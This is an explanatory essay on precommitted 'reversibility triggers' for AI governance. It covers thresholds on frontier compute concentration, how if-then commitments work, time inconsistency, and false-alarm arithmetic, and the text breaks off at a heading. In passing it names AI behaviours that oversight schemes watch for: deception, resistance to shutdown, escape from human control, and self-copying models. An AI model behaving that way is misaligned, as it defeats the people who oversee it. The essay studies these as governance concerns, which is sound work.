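# Tying Indicators of Reversibility to Precommitted Responses in the AI Transition

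## What is a reversibility trigger?

A reversibility trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, for acting before a social arrangement becomes too hard to undo. An indicator measures how easily people could still reverse the arrangement, and once it passes a set value, the rule requires a specified response. The idea has entered discussions of AI governance because advanced AI may concentrate a great deal of power in a few hands, and may do so faster than legislatures and courts usually act.

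Suppose a law requires the competition authority to open an antitrust inquiry if any one developer holds more than 40 per cent of frontier computing power, meaning the specialised chips that train and run the most capable AI systems. This law has the parts that any trigger needs. The indicator is the developer's share of the chips, which some body has to measure, perhaps a statistics office that collects quarterly returns from chip makers and data-centre owners. The threshold is 40 per cent. Crossing it has no legal effect until an official finds that it has happened, and this finding is the determination. The response is the inquiry.

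The default, the override and the stand-down condition are less conspicuous than the other clauses but matter as much. The default determines what happens if nobody acts after the determination. The inquiry may open automatically on the thirtieth day, or it may not open at all. An override lets a specified body, such as a two-thirds majority of the legislature, suspend the response where it would do harm. The stand-down condition sets when the response ends, for example once the share has stayed below 35 per cent for a year. Setting that figure well below the 40 per cent threshold keeps the inquiry from opening and closing each time the share moves slightly above or below 40.

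The law can fail at each of these parts. The developer can rent chips through another company so that the statistics office misses them. The official can put off the determination, which prevents the response from being triggered. This is called non-declaration, and it breaks no rule unless the law also sets a deadline for the determination.

### Reversibility and lock-in

Reversibility is how far a society can still undo an arrangement, without harm or expense it couldn't bear, if it later wants to. Lock-in is the state in which people can no longer undo the arrangement in practice, even if most of them want to. Either term can apply to a good or a bad arrangement. A party that wins every election for thirty years because voters like it has not caused lock-in, provided voters could still remove it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example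 of lock-in in which two states use AI to bind their automated militaries to a treaty, and the treaty still binds them after both regret it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such cases mainly because of speed. Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, they argue, a century of technological progress could arrive in less than a decade, while terms of office, treaty negotiations and the training of people would still take years. Institutions that normally learn by trial and error would have little time to do so. AI could also make an imposed settlement last, because a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and restore its whole workforce from it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that institutions built on such systems could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. Much of this depends on the forecast of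 a century's progress in a decade, which is open to dispute. If progress is slower, the same mechanisms still work, but ordinary politics has longer to notice and resist them.

Three indicators cover the losses that matter most here. Frontier concentration is the degree to which a few developers hold the most capable AI systems, or the computing power behind them. It could become permanent if a lead keeps growing on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which an economy has size exp(tⁿ) at time t, and the follower grows exactly as the leader did, but a fixed interval c later. The leader is exp((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ) times as large as the follower. With n = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, that ratio stays constant. With n = 2 and c = 1, it rises from about 20 at t = 1 to about 150 at t = 2.

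Fallback capacity is the staff, skills, records and equipment that let an organisation carry on if it loses an AI system. Its loss could become permanent if people forget much faster than they relearn. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of human skill under delegation to AI. In the model, skill returns orders of magnitude more slowly than it is lost, so a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. That recovery time is a model result rather than an observation, and according to the paper, current evidence supports the model's decay rates but not the critical thresholds it predicts. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, reaches a similar result for public institutions. In his simulations, human capacity falls to an "irreversibility threshold" within 15 to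 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. This is a speculative workshop paper by a single author, and its dates are better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

Electoral competition is the degree to which elections can still remove those in power. Rulers today depend on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse an order or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with an automated army and bureaucracy would not depend on these people, and so could stay in power after losing an election.

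For each of these, there may be a point of no return, after which a response would no longer restore reversibility. People may not notice when it passes. For example, an antitrust inquiry that takes four years is already too late when it opens if the developer's lead will become insurmountable in two.

### From automatic response to advice

Triggers differ most in how much they leave to the people who must respond. The same 40 per cent threshold could carry any of these consequences:

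| Form of the response | What follows the determination | What the authority can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | The inquiry opens on a fixed date | Nothing, unless somebody uses the override |
| Rebuttable presumption | The law treats the developer as dominant unless the developer disproves it | Whether the developer's evidence is good enough |
| Duty to act or explain | The authority opens an inquiry or publishes its reasons for not doing so | Whether to act, at the price of giving reasons |
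| Duty to consult or publish | The authority consults other regulators or releases the figures | Everything else |

As a legislature moves down the table, a false alarm does less harm, but the authority can more easily avoid acting on a true one. The presumption is unusual because it shifts the burden of proof from the authority, which would otherwise have to prove dominance, to the developer, which has to find evidence against it. A duty to explain constrains the authority if a court can review its reasons, but has little effect if they only appear in an annual report that nobody reads.

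Most AI policy proposals fall towards the mild end. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, discusses thresholds for disclosure, outside assessment and reporting harmful events. These might use the amount of computation that went into a model or its number of users. The report calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the number. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that states agree "red lines" for AI crises. Crossing one would activate protocols such as reporting on threats from AI-enabled biological weapons design. The institute adds that whether states use any such commitment in a crisis would still depend on political will at the time.

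A rule can also require stronger responses as the indicator worsens, for example publication at 30 per cent and an inquiry at 40. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a graded scale of this sort, borrowed from the warning methods of intelligence agencies. It runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any sign of an AI system escaping human control, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

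### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

The closest precursor to the reversibility trigger is the "if-then commitment", which comes from work on dangerous AI capabilities. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the framework and credits the term to another paper. Each commitment is a promise that if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky helped in 2023 with the ideas behind company policies of this type, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

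In his worked example, the capability that sets off the duty, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the novice has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The notes roughly define the novice as someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance as, for instance, above 10 per cent. If a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

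Nobody can run the decisive test, which would have amateurs build real weapons. Evaluators use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in or, most often, questions about chemistry and biology that are strictly easier than building a weapon. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the tripwire. Because the tests are imprecise, Karnofsky allows for a buffer, so that mitigations are required once results suggest the tripwire is near. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he added "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. A model that passed them might still lack the dangerous capability, but developers would have no practical way left to find out, and he thinks they should arguably then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

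Part of a trigger's appeal is political, because people who disagree about when or whether a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same commitment. Those who think it never will expect little expense beyond the testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made a version of this argument to advocates of "evidence-based" regulation, saying that if they meant it, they should name the evidence that would warrant action.

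Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and he looked to outside auditors and eventually to regulation. He also accepted that early commitments might contain an escape clause releasing a developer if a rival outside the scheme came close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is an override of the trigger that the developer can invoke for itself.

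### When the condition is a property of society

Replacing "a model has capability X" with "one developer holds 40 per cent of frontier computing power" keeps the form of the commitment but changes how it works. A developer can hold back its own model, but no single party controls its share of computing power. If a rival closes a data centre, the leading developer may cross the threshold without buying any chips. The available responses also differ. A developer can always, in principle, leave a capable model undeployed. A concentrated market or a hollowed-out ministry already exists by the time anyone measures it, so the response has to repair the damage, which is usually slower and less certain than refraining from deployment.

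Reversibility is also harder to measure than capability. Evaluators argue about capability tests, but they can rerun them and they agree on which model they are testing. To measure control of computing power, they would first have to agree on whether rented chips count and whether they belong to the owner or the renter. Reversibility is also a claim about what would happen if people tried to undo something, and the only conclusive test is to try. A partial trial is feasible for fallback capacity. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" in which people work without AI, which would reveal a good deal about whether they still can. The other indicators have no test that easy. For example, the best proof that elections can remove a government is that a government loses one and leaves office.

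It also matters who must respond, because that party may have a reason not to. A company testing its own model has a conflict of interest, but a regulator can oversee it. When the indicator is electoral competition, the government that would have to act on the warning may be the one making itself harder to vote out. The problem is milder when the indicator is concentration among developers, but a state may still be reluctant to act because it depends on the leading developer for its defence or wants a national champion. If the response falls to the party gaining power, it needs a default that takes effect without that party's consent.

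Karnofsky doubted that his framework would extend to risks that build up through many small incidents. He thought these may be too hard to anticipate, and that society may handle them best by noticing and reacting to dangerous trends. This is a serious objection, because concentration and the decay of skills build up in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw the opposite lesson from gradual change. They argue that if each step is modest, people may never agree that something serious is under way, so it would help to settle beforehand on a "trigger point" for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the automation of half the labour of machine-learning researchers. One of Karnofsky's own criteria also supports extending the idea. His tripwire sketch leaves out dangers that society could contain after seeing the first incidents, such as AI-assisted fraud, which banks would learn to detect.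 Learning afterwards does not help with lock-in, so this criterion does not exclude it. Karnofsky's doubt still applies to the response, because even when an indicator can track a slow trend well enough, it is much harder to write down years ahead what a government should do about it.

Published work has barely addressed that problem, because nearly all of it concerns what AI models can do or how they behave. Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires are all capabilities: two involve chemical and biological weapons, two cyber operations, one persuasion and one automating AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's seven indicators, which include deception and resistance to shutdown, describe how AI systems behave. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also concerns models, and argues that they have already met or nearly met the conditions people might have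 written down in 2020.

There is very little on the other side. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) comes closest in subject. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside the people, the state and business, asks where AI concentrates power or erodes accountability, and proposes checks and balances among the four. MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger point measures how far AI has replaced one group of workers, but they attach no response to it. Neither proposal has a record of use, so evidence on whether governments obey triggers has to come from fields that have used them for longer.

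## Why commit in advance rather than decide when the time comes?

A government could watch an indicator and decide how to respond once it has worsened. By then it would know more about the technology and the harm than anyone knows now. Committing in advance therefore makes sense only if waiting has a drawback that outweighs this better information. The best-known drawback is what economists call time inconsistency, where a plan that is best when people make it may not be best for the person who has to carry it out.

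### Time inconsistency

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) use houses on a flood plain to illustrate the problem. Society would be better off if nobody built there. But once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost, so a government that decides on the merits at the time will protect the houses. Builders foresee this and build. If they believed the government would refuse, they would not build, and there would be no houses to protect.

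A competition authority could end up in the same position. A developer that expects the authority to leave it alone once hospitals and the army rely on its models has a reason to get them to adopt those models quickly.

The mathematics is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the social objective that everyone shares. People make their first decision with the later policy in mind, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

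∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that chose the whole plan at the start would add a further term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do earlier. It disappears only if people ignore the later policy or if their early decisions don't affect S. On the flood plain, people take the later policy into account and their early decisions affect S.

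Kydland and Prescott's main application is inflation. In their model, unemployment is u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*, where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. Unemployment falls below u* only when inflation exceeds expectations. The government is therefore tempted to create surprise inflation, but people learn to expect it, and the economy ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment. This happens even though nobody in the model is foolish or selfish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that the result holds even in a society of identical households, with no despot and no conflict of interest.

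Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest, for example, that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. A published threshold of 40 per cent is simple enough that departures would be easy to see. A two-year delay would suit AI less well, because the leading developer could pass the threshold before the rule took effect.

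### When the government has its own interests

The problem is worse with reversibility because the people who must respond often don't share the general interest. Suppose a response causes a loss of 4 and prevents a loss of 10, so adopting it in advance is worth 6 to society. The government in office when the threshold is crossed bears the whole loss of 4, perhaps as slower growth before an election. It gains only 3 from preventing the larger loss, most of which would come after it has left office. Responding would leave this government worse off by 1, so it declines. A commitment changes its decision only if the government would lose more than 1 by breaking it, for instance through lost votes or a defeat in court.

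A penalty of just over 1 is small, but it is enough only if the government gains nothing from lock-in. If it also expects a benefit of 5 from leaving things as they are, because the concentrated industry helps it stay in power, the penalty has to exceed 6.

Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, distinguishes two ways to make a commitment hold. People can remove an option, as Hernán Cortés did when he sank his boats so that his men could not retreat, or they can penalize choosing it. Laws can only penalize, because enough people can always agree to disregard a law. Sánchez-Cuenca concludes that institutional commitments are never fully credible.

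A higher penalty for reneging also makes a commitment harder to obtain. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, give this penalty as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments on exchange rates. Sánchez-Cuenca similarly argues that the conditions that make legislation hard to repeal also make it hard to pass. He sees two ways around this. A simple majority can adopt a rule that only a two-thirds majority can change, or legislators can act at a moment of unusual agreement, such as after a crisis or scandal.

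### The value of keeping options open

Irreversibility is a second reason to act early, and it applies even if nobody has bad incentives. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden downside when more information is coming. The value lost is called "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

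Suppose a ministry is considering closing the school where it trains staff to work without AI. Closing it now saves 10, and closing it in a year saves 9. The school will be worth 18 if the AI system proves unreliable and nothing if the system works. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the school is worth 9 on average, and closing it now would seem right if the ministry could learn nothing by waiting. If the ministry will find out within a year whether the system works, waiting is worth 13.5 on average, because half the time it closes the school and saves 9, and half the time it keeps a school worth 18. A year's delay without learning anything would be worth only 9. The difference, 4.5, is the quasi-option value.

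This supports responding early to an uncertain warning, with two qualifications. First, Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. But much of what a ministry learns about an AI system comes from using it, so a ministry that holds off entirely may know little more a year later. A limited trial, with the school still open, fits the argument better. Second, responses can be irreversible too. A court that breaks up a developer may find it very hard to put the company back together, so it should want more evidence than a regulator who only demands figures.

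### When the will to act comes too late

Option value depends on the government still being able to use the option once it has learned enough, which may not be the case in the AI transition. As an arrangement becomes entrenched, evidence of harm makes people more willing to act, but the entrenchment makes action less effective.

Barnett (2026) describes both tendencies in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett writes that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive international inspections today, but may do so later if they come to believe that the alternative is a race to catastrophe. In the meantime, chips spread to places that inspectors cannot find, and developers need fewer chips to train a given model.

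The invented figures below illustrate the effect for the leading developer's share of frontier computing power. In each row, the government makes a single decision at that point.

| Developer's share | Chance that the government acts | Chance that action would still work | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 40% | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 23% |
| 60% | 70% | 20% | 14% |
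| 70% | 90% | 5% | 5% |

A government that decides at the time has at most a 23 per cent chance of success. Suppose a trigger at 40 per cent raises the chance that it acts at that point from 20 per cent to 70. Its chance of success becomes 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. Even if governments obeyed the trigger only three times in ten, the chance would be 24 per cent, slightly better than the best row of the table.

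However, such a trigger requires action when few people see a problem, so it depends heavily on the penalty for ignoring it. That penalty may shrink, because the courts, voters and rival parties that impose it may weaken as the incumbent grows stronger. The will to act may not rise either. Barnett also expects society to become dependent on AI and developers to lobby harder. Either could make voters less willing to support restrictions, which would further weaken the case for waiting.

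### The case for discretion

Rules fail when something unforeseen happens. A new training method, for example, might make computing power a poor guide to who leads. Orphanides (1999), in a Federal Reserve Board paper, reworked the monetary problem without a built-in conflict between stable prices and full employment. He found that when discretion offers useful flexibility, adopting a rule can still be optimal, but only in certain circumstances.

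People can also follow the letter of a rule but not its purpose. The developer might split its data centres between two companies with the same owners, so that each company holds 21 per cent. The competition authority might open its inquiry on the thirtieth day, assign one official to it and close it a month later. The simple rules that Kydland and Prescott wanted make open disobedience easy to spot, but they also make it easy to see how to comply only on paper.

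A deeper doubt is whether people who precommit are binding themselves or others. Writers on precommitment usually begin with Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, traces the political version back to Spinoza, who compared kings bound by fundamental laws to Ulysses. Elster had explored such comparisons in an earlier book, but by 2000 he had come to doubt them. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments*, he credits his change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding, and he notes that even Ulysses constrained others by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

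Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gives the order or the one who later begs for release. The question is even harder to answer for a society. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out two objections from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. First, Ulysses knows that the song will cloud his judgement, but a later majority may disagree in good faith with an earlier one, and nobody has grounds for calling the earlier view the society's real one. Second, the crew follows exact instructions, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles. Kis replies that precommitment doesn't require the later self to be irrational, because people can reasonably bind themselves to a procedure that is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. They can also control those who apply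 it without giving them exact instructions.

A numerical trigger partly avoids Waldron's second objection, because "40 per cent" leaves less to interpret than "equal protection", although someone must still decide which chips count. His first objection is strongest when a rule imposes the earlier generation's preferences. A trigger that keeps elections competitive or preserves working alternatives to one developer leaves later majorities with more choices, including the choice to accept concentration. Seip's remark still fits such a trigger fairly well, because it mostly restrains future governments and companies. That isn't a fault in itself, but it lets the legislators who choose the threshold aim it at a rival.

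The timing of the commitment also matters. Sánchez-Cuenca reports an argument by the political scientist Adam Przeworski that real governments, unlike Ulysses, have already heard the Sirens when they commit themselves. The interests pressing for bad decisions will then press for bad commitments. A government already dependent on one developer might promise it long-term protection and call this a national AI strategy. Sánchez-Cuenca answers that rulers can learn from earlier temptations. His example is a king who knows from past wars that he will seize money in the next one, so he gives up that power while at peace. This favours adopting triggers before the leading developers become indispensable, though some governments may already be too late.

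### Lohmann's escape clause

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise between rules and discretion, in which the government can override the rule but incurs a penalty for doing so. In her model the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. This keeps inflation low, but the banker responds too little to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, subject to the penalty. The banker sets policy freely after ordinary shocks, when the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, but gives way to the government after extreme shocks to avoid being dismissed.

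The price of an override should equal the part of the response's benefit that goes to other people. In the earlier example, responding prevents a loss of 10 and the government gains 3 of that, so the right price is 7. The government will obey the trigger whenever the cost of the response, c, minus 3 is less than the price of an override. At a price of 7, it obeys exactly when c is below 10, which is when responding benefits society. At a price of 2, it would override any response that cost more than 5, and at a price of 20, it would go ahead with a response costing 22 to prevent a loss of 10.

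No legislature will know these numbers, but it can make overrides harder in rough steps, by requiring published reasons, then a vote, then a two-thirds majority, and by making each override expire after six months. A two-thirds rule barely constrains a government that already controls two-thirds of the seats. The clause can also be undermined if developers expect the government to use it, because they will keep expanding and responding will cost more when the threshold is crossed. The override will then look justified, just as levees look justified once people have built houses on the floodplain.

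### Barnett's case against waiting for a signal

All this assumes that a useful threshold exists, which Barnett doubts. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. According to the paper, there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return", so governments should act now to preserve their options rather than wait for evidence that may arrive too late.

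The option Barnett wants to preserve is a ban on training runs above a set amount of computation, with AI chips gathered in monitored data centres and each state able to check the others. The paper lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose that option and rates how reversible each one is:

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and gains from running models for longer; development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; release of models that can copy themselves and run without human help |
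| Difficult to reverse (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failure of restrictions on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
| Reversible (4) | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

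These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. All five of the worst pathways involve knowledge or software, which is hard to recall once people have copied it. Even if a developer deletes a dangerous model, it cannot prove to other states that no copy survives. The paper also cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At those rates, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 170 to 3,300 a year from now, so a fixed threshold could become obsolete before a legislature had finished debating it.

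Barnett proposes tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring developers to report capabilities, and starting diplomacy between the United States and China. The paper argues that these measures would impose relatively small burdens today.

A supporter of triggers can answer that a threshold only has to come comfortably before the point of no return, much as Karnofsky's buffer requires mitigations while a dangerous capability is still some way off. Barnett relies on signals too. The paper recommends that governments track capabilities so that they know when to impose restraint, and its suggestion that the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model should probably trigger monitoring of its developer is already an if-then rule. Preserving an option also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. A later government with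 the incentives in the worked example may keep perfect records of every chip and still do nothing.

These replies work best for slow changes such as growing dependence on AI, where a cautious threshold can leave time to respond. They don't help with sudden changes. If someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the indicator may first cross its threshold after the point of no return, when only precautions already in place will make any difference. The two approaches also overlap, since a trigger based on computing power needs the chip records that Barnett wants.

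However, they conflict over concentration. Barnett would limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting from a few large data centres, because governments can watch those more easily. This would keep AI easier for states to restrain, but it could also push the leading owners of computing power over a concentration threshold. Such a threshold is partly meant to limit the political influence of AI companies, which Barnett rates as reversible. A government that follows Barnett's advice would therefore need some other check on the companies that own the data centres.

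### Five ways a trigger fails

A trigger can fail even when its authors chose a sensible threshold. The 40 per cent law provides an example of each way.

**Non-declaration.** The share reaches 43 per cent, but the official delays the determination, perhaps by asking for another year of data. The government then doesn't need an override and avoids the consequences of using one.

In an override, the government or legislature suspends the inquiry after the determination. This counts as a failure only when those in power do it to spare themselves the burden of a worthwhile response.

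**Redefinition of the threshold.** The law stays in force, but the legislature raises the figure to 50 per cent, or the regulator stops counting rented chips. The developer no longer exceeds the limit, although its position hasn't changed. Some revisions are honest, because indicators go out of date, and the timing of a revision is often the best clue to whether it is honest. Sánchez-Cuenca describes a 1985 US law that prescribed automatic spending cuts if the deficit missed its targets. Congress changed the schedule in 1987.

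A legislature can withdraw the rule by repealing the law, and a company can do so by deleting the promise from its policy. Congress repealed its deficit law in 1990 through the same procedure it had used to pass it. Withdrawing a rule is usually more visible than not declaring that an indicator has been reached, but it ends every future response as well as the current one.

The developer or the government may influence the body that measures the indicator, so that it reports 37 per cent when the true share is 43. An honest official who relies on that figure would then see no crossed threshold to declare. Making the monitor more independent protects it from pressure, but Sánchez-Cuenca warns that the more autonomy a government gives an agent, the more easily the agent can use it against the government's purposes.

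## Where should the threshold sit, and how often would it misfire?

Remedies are slow, so a threshold has to come well before the point of no return. But the lower a legislature sets it, the more often it will trigger responses to arrangements that would never have become permanent. The legislature therefore has to work out how much warning the response needs, and then how many false alarms people will tolerate to get it.

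### The lead-time rule

Let P be the estimated point of no return and g the indicator's yearly movement towards it. Let m, d and e be the years needed to measure the indicator, decide on a response and bring it into effect. The highest threshold that still leaves enough time is

T = P − g(m + d + e).

Suppose a developer's share of frontier computing power is rising by 8 points a year, and nobody could undo its lead once that share reached 70 per cent. The statistics office needs a year to collect and check the figures, the competition authority needs another to choose a remedy, and the remedy needs three more to take effect. The share rises by 40 points in those five years, so the threshold should be 30 per cent. The 40 per cent threshold in the example law would leave only three years and nine months, and a contested antitrust case alone can take longer than that.

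If the share rose by 12 points a year, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, which several developers might exceed from the start. A faster response would then be more useful than an even lower threshold. If the remedy worked within two years, the threshold could be 46 per cent even with the share rising by 12 points a year.

The formula assumes that the indicator grows by a constant factor, r, each year. The threshold is then the point of no return divided by r to the power of the delay in years. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, reports that the computation used to train notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At fourfold growth, a response that took five years would need a threshold at about a thousandth of the point of no return. For an indicator that rises this fast, only responses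 that take weeks or months are practical.

P is also a guess. Suppose it is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent. The average is still 70, but a threshold of 30 would now leave enough time in only three cases out of five. A threshold of 20 would be early enough in four, and 10 in all five. Uncertainty about P lowers the threshold whenever responding late is worse than responding early, which is usually true of lock-in. If the range of guesses is wide enough, the formula gives a threshold below the indicator's present value, which means the response should begin now, as Barnett holds.

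### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose 5 of every 100 cases are heading for lock-in, and a test catches 80 per cent of these but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It would give 4 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of its alarms would be right. A test that sounds accurate can still give mostly false alarms when harmless cases are much more common than dangerous ones.

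In general, if b is the share of cases heading for lock-in (the base rate), s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of harmless cases that it flags, the chance that an alarm is right is

p = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f].

With the same test, the chance that an alarm is correct is 7 per cent if the base rate is 1 in 100, and 67 per cent if it is 20 in 100. Nobody has a record of past AI lock-ins from which to calculate the base rate, so two reasonable people could disagree that much about the same alarm.

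Reducing wrong flags helps more than catching the last dangerous case. If the test caught all five dangerous cases, only 34 per cent of its flags would be correct. If it caught four and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of harmless cases, 68 per cent of its flags would be correct.

### When is a doubtful alarm worth acting on?

An alarm that is probably wrong can still justify a response. Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm, and L the net loss from failing to respond to a true one. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Responding is therefore better when

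p > C / (C + L).

The response in the earlier example cost 4 and prevented a loss of 10, so C is 4 and L is 6. The alarm has to be right at least 40 per cent of the time to justify that response, so an alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time isn't good enough. A lighter response, such as making the developer publish its chip purchases, might cost 0.5 and prevent a loss of 3. The alarm would then have to be right only 17 per cent of the time, so the same 30 per cent alarm would justify it. A response can therefore have a low threshold if it costs little relative to the loss it prevents.

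A legislature should apply this test to the cases that a lower threshold would add. If it is considering lowering the threshold from 40 per cent to 35, it needs to know how often a developer with a share between 35 and 40 per cent is heading for lock-in. The average for all developers above 35 per cent will overstate the risk in that range, because it includes developers with shares of 60 per cent.

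This rule conflicts with the lead-time rule when the remedy is strong. Breaking up a company takes years, which calls for a low threshold, but doing so on a false alarm would cause great harm, so there is also reason to set the threshold high. A graded response can ease the conflict. At 30 per cent, the authority might gather evidence and draft a remedy, with little harm to anyone. If this preparation cut the remaining delay from five years to two, the authority could wait until 54 per cent to break up the company, when it would have better evidence.

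Some people will put L very high, because lock-in might last for centuries. If L is 396 and C is 4, a probability above 1 per cent is enough to justify a response. This reasoning can justify almost any response unless C includes the risk that the response itself causes a lock-in. For example, a state might take emergency control of all computing power and never give it back.

C should also include the effect of a false alarm on later ones, since each makes the authority less likely to act on the next. In the example, a true alarm comes after more than two false ones on average. Suppose the authority has a 90 per cent chance of acting on the first alarm, and each false alarm cuts that chance by a fifth. After two false alarms, it falls to 58 per cent. A successful response may also make the authority less likely to act next time, because if an inquiry restores competition and prevents lock-in,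 the developer can say that the danger was imaginary.

### The Sahm rule in 2024

One American recession indicator is an alarm that people could not agree how to read. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, designed it so that the government could start stimulus payments without waiting for a political decision. The rule compares the average unemployment rate over three months with the lowest such average of the previous year, and a rise of half a percentage point or more indicates that a recession has begun (Fortune, 2024). The news outlet SAN counted 11 alarms since 1953, and the economy was already in recession for 10 of them.

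The jobs report of 2 August 2024 triggered the Sahm rule. Unemployment had reached 4.3 per cent, up from 3.4 per cent in April 2023 (Congressional Research Service, *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, 2024). But Sahm told Fortune that day that she wasn't worried that the country was in recession at that moment (Daniel, *This recession indicator is flashing red*, 2024). Three days later she called the economy "uncomfortably close" to one, but thought it would be inappropriate for the central bank to act immediately (Anstey, *The U.S. is ‘uncomfortably close’ to a recession, says Sahm Rule creator*, 2024).

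Her doubts were about why unemployment had risen. Unemployment rises when employers lay people off, but also when more people start looking for work. Immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic had enlarged the workforce. The Congressional Research Service noted that employment was still growing, which is unusual in a recession, and that only the labour market showed any weakness. US output kept growing for the rest of the year.

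The reading was also very close to the threshold. Wikipedia's article *Sahm rule* gives it as 0.53 and adds that the commentator Mike Shedlock got 0.49 by rounding the unemployment figures differently. A law with the same threshold would have had to specify how many decimal places to use in the calculation.

Congress had never adopted the automatic payments, as the magazine Reason pointed out, so the alarm had no legal effect, though share prices fell sharply that day. If the payments had been law, the government would have sent out money while the economy was growing, against the judgement of the rule's inventor.

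Employ America, a research group, concluded instead that because people usually design such rules to avoid false alarms, a recession may be likely, or even under way, before the rule triggers. The rule is therefore much more useful for responding to a recession than for preventing one. The group still thought the Federal Reserve should cut interest rates, even if the alarm proved false, because the Fed's job is to manage risk. This is the cost rule applied to a response the Fed can easily reverse.

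The Sahm rule has a good record partly because it fires only after a recession has begun. A reversibility trigger can't wait for lock-in to begin, so it will give more false alarms. It also has no equivalent of the Sahm rule's 11 past cases from which to estimate how many.

### What happens when people know the threshold

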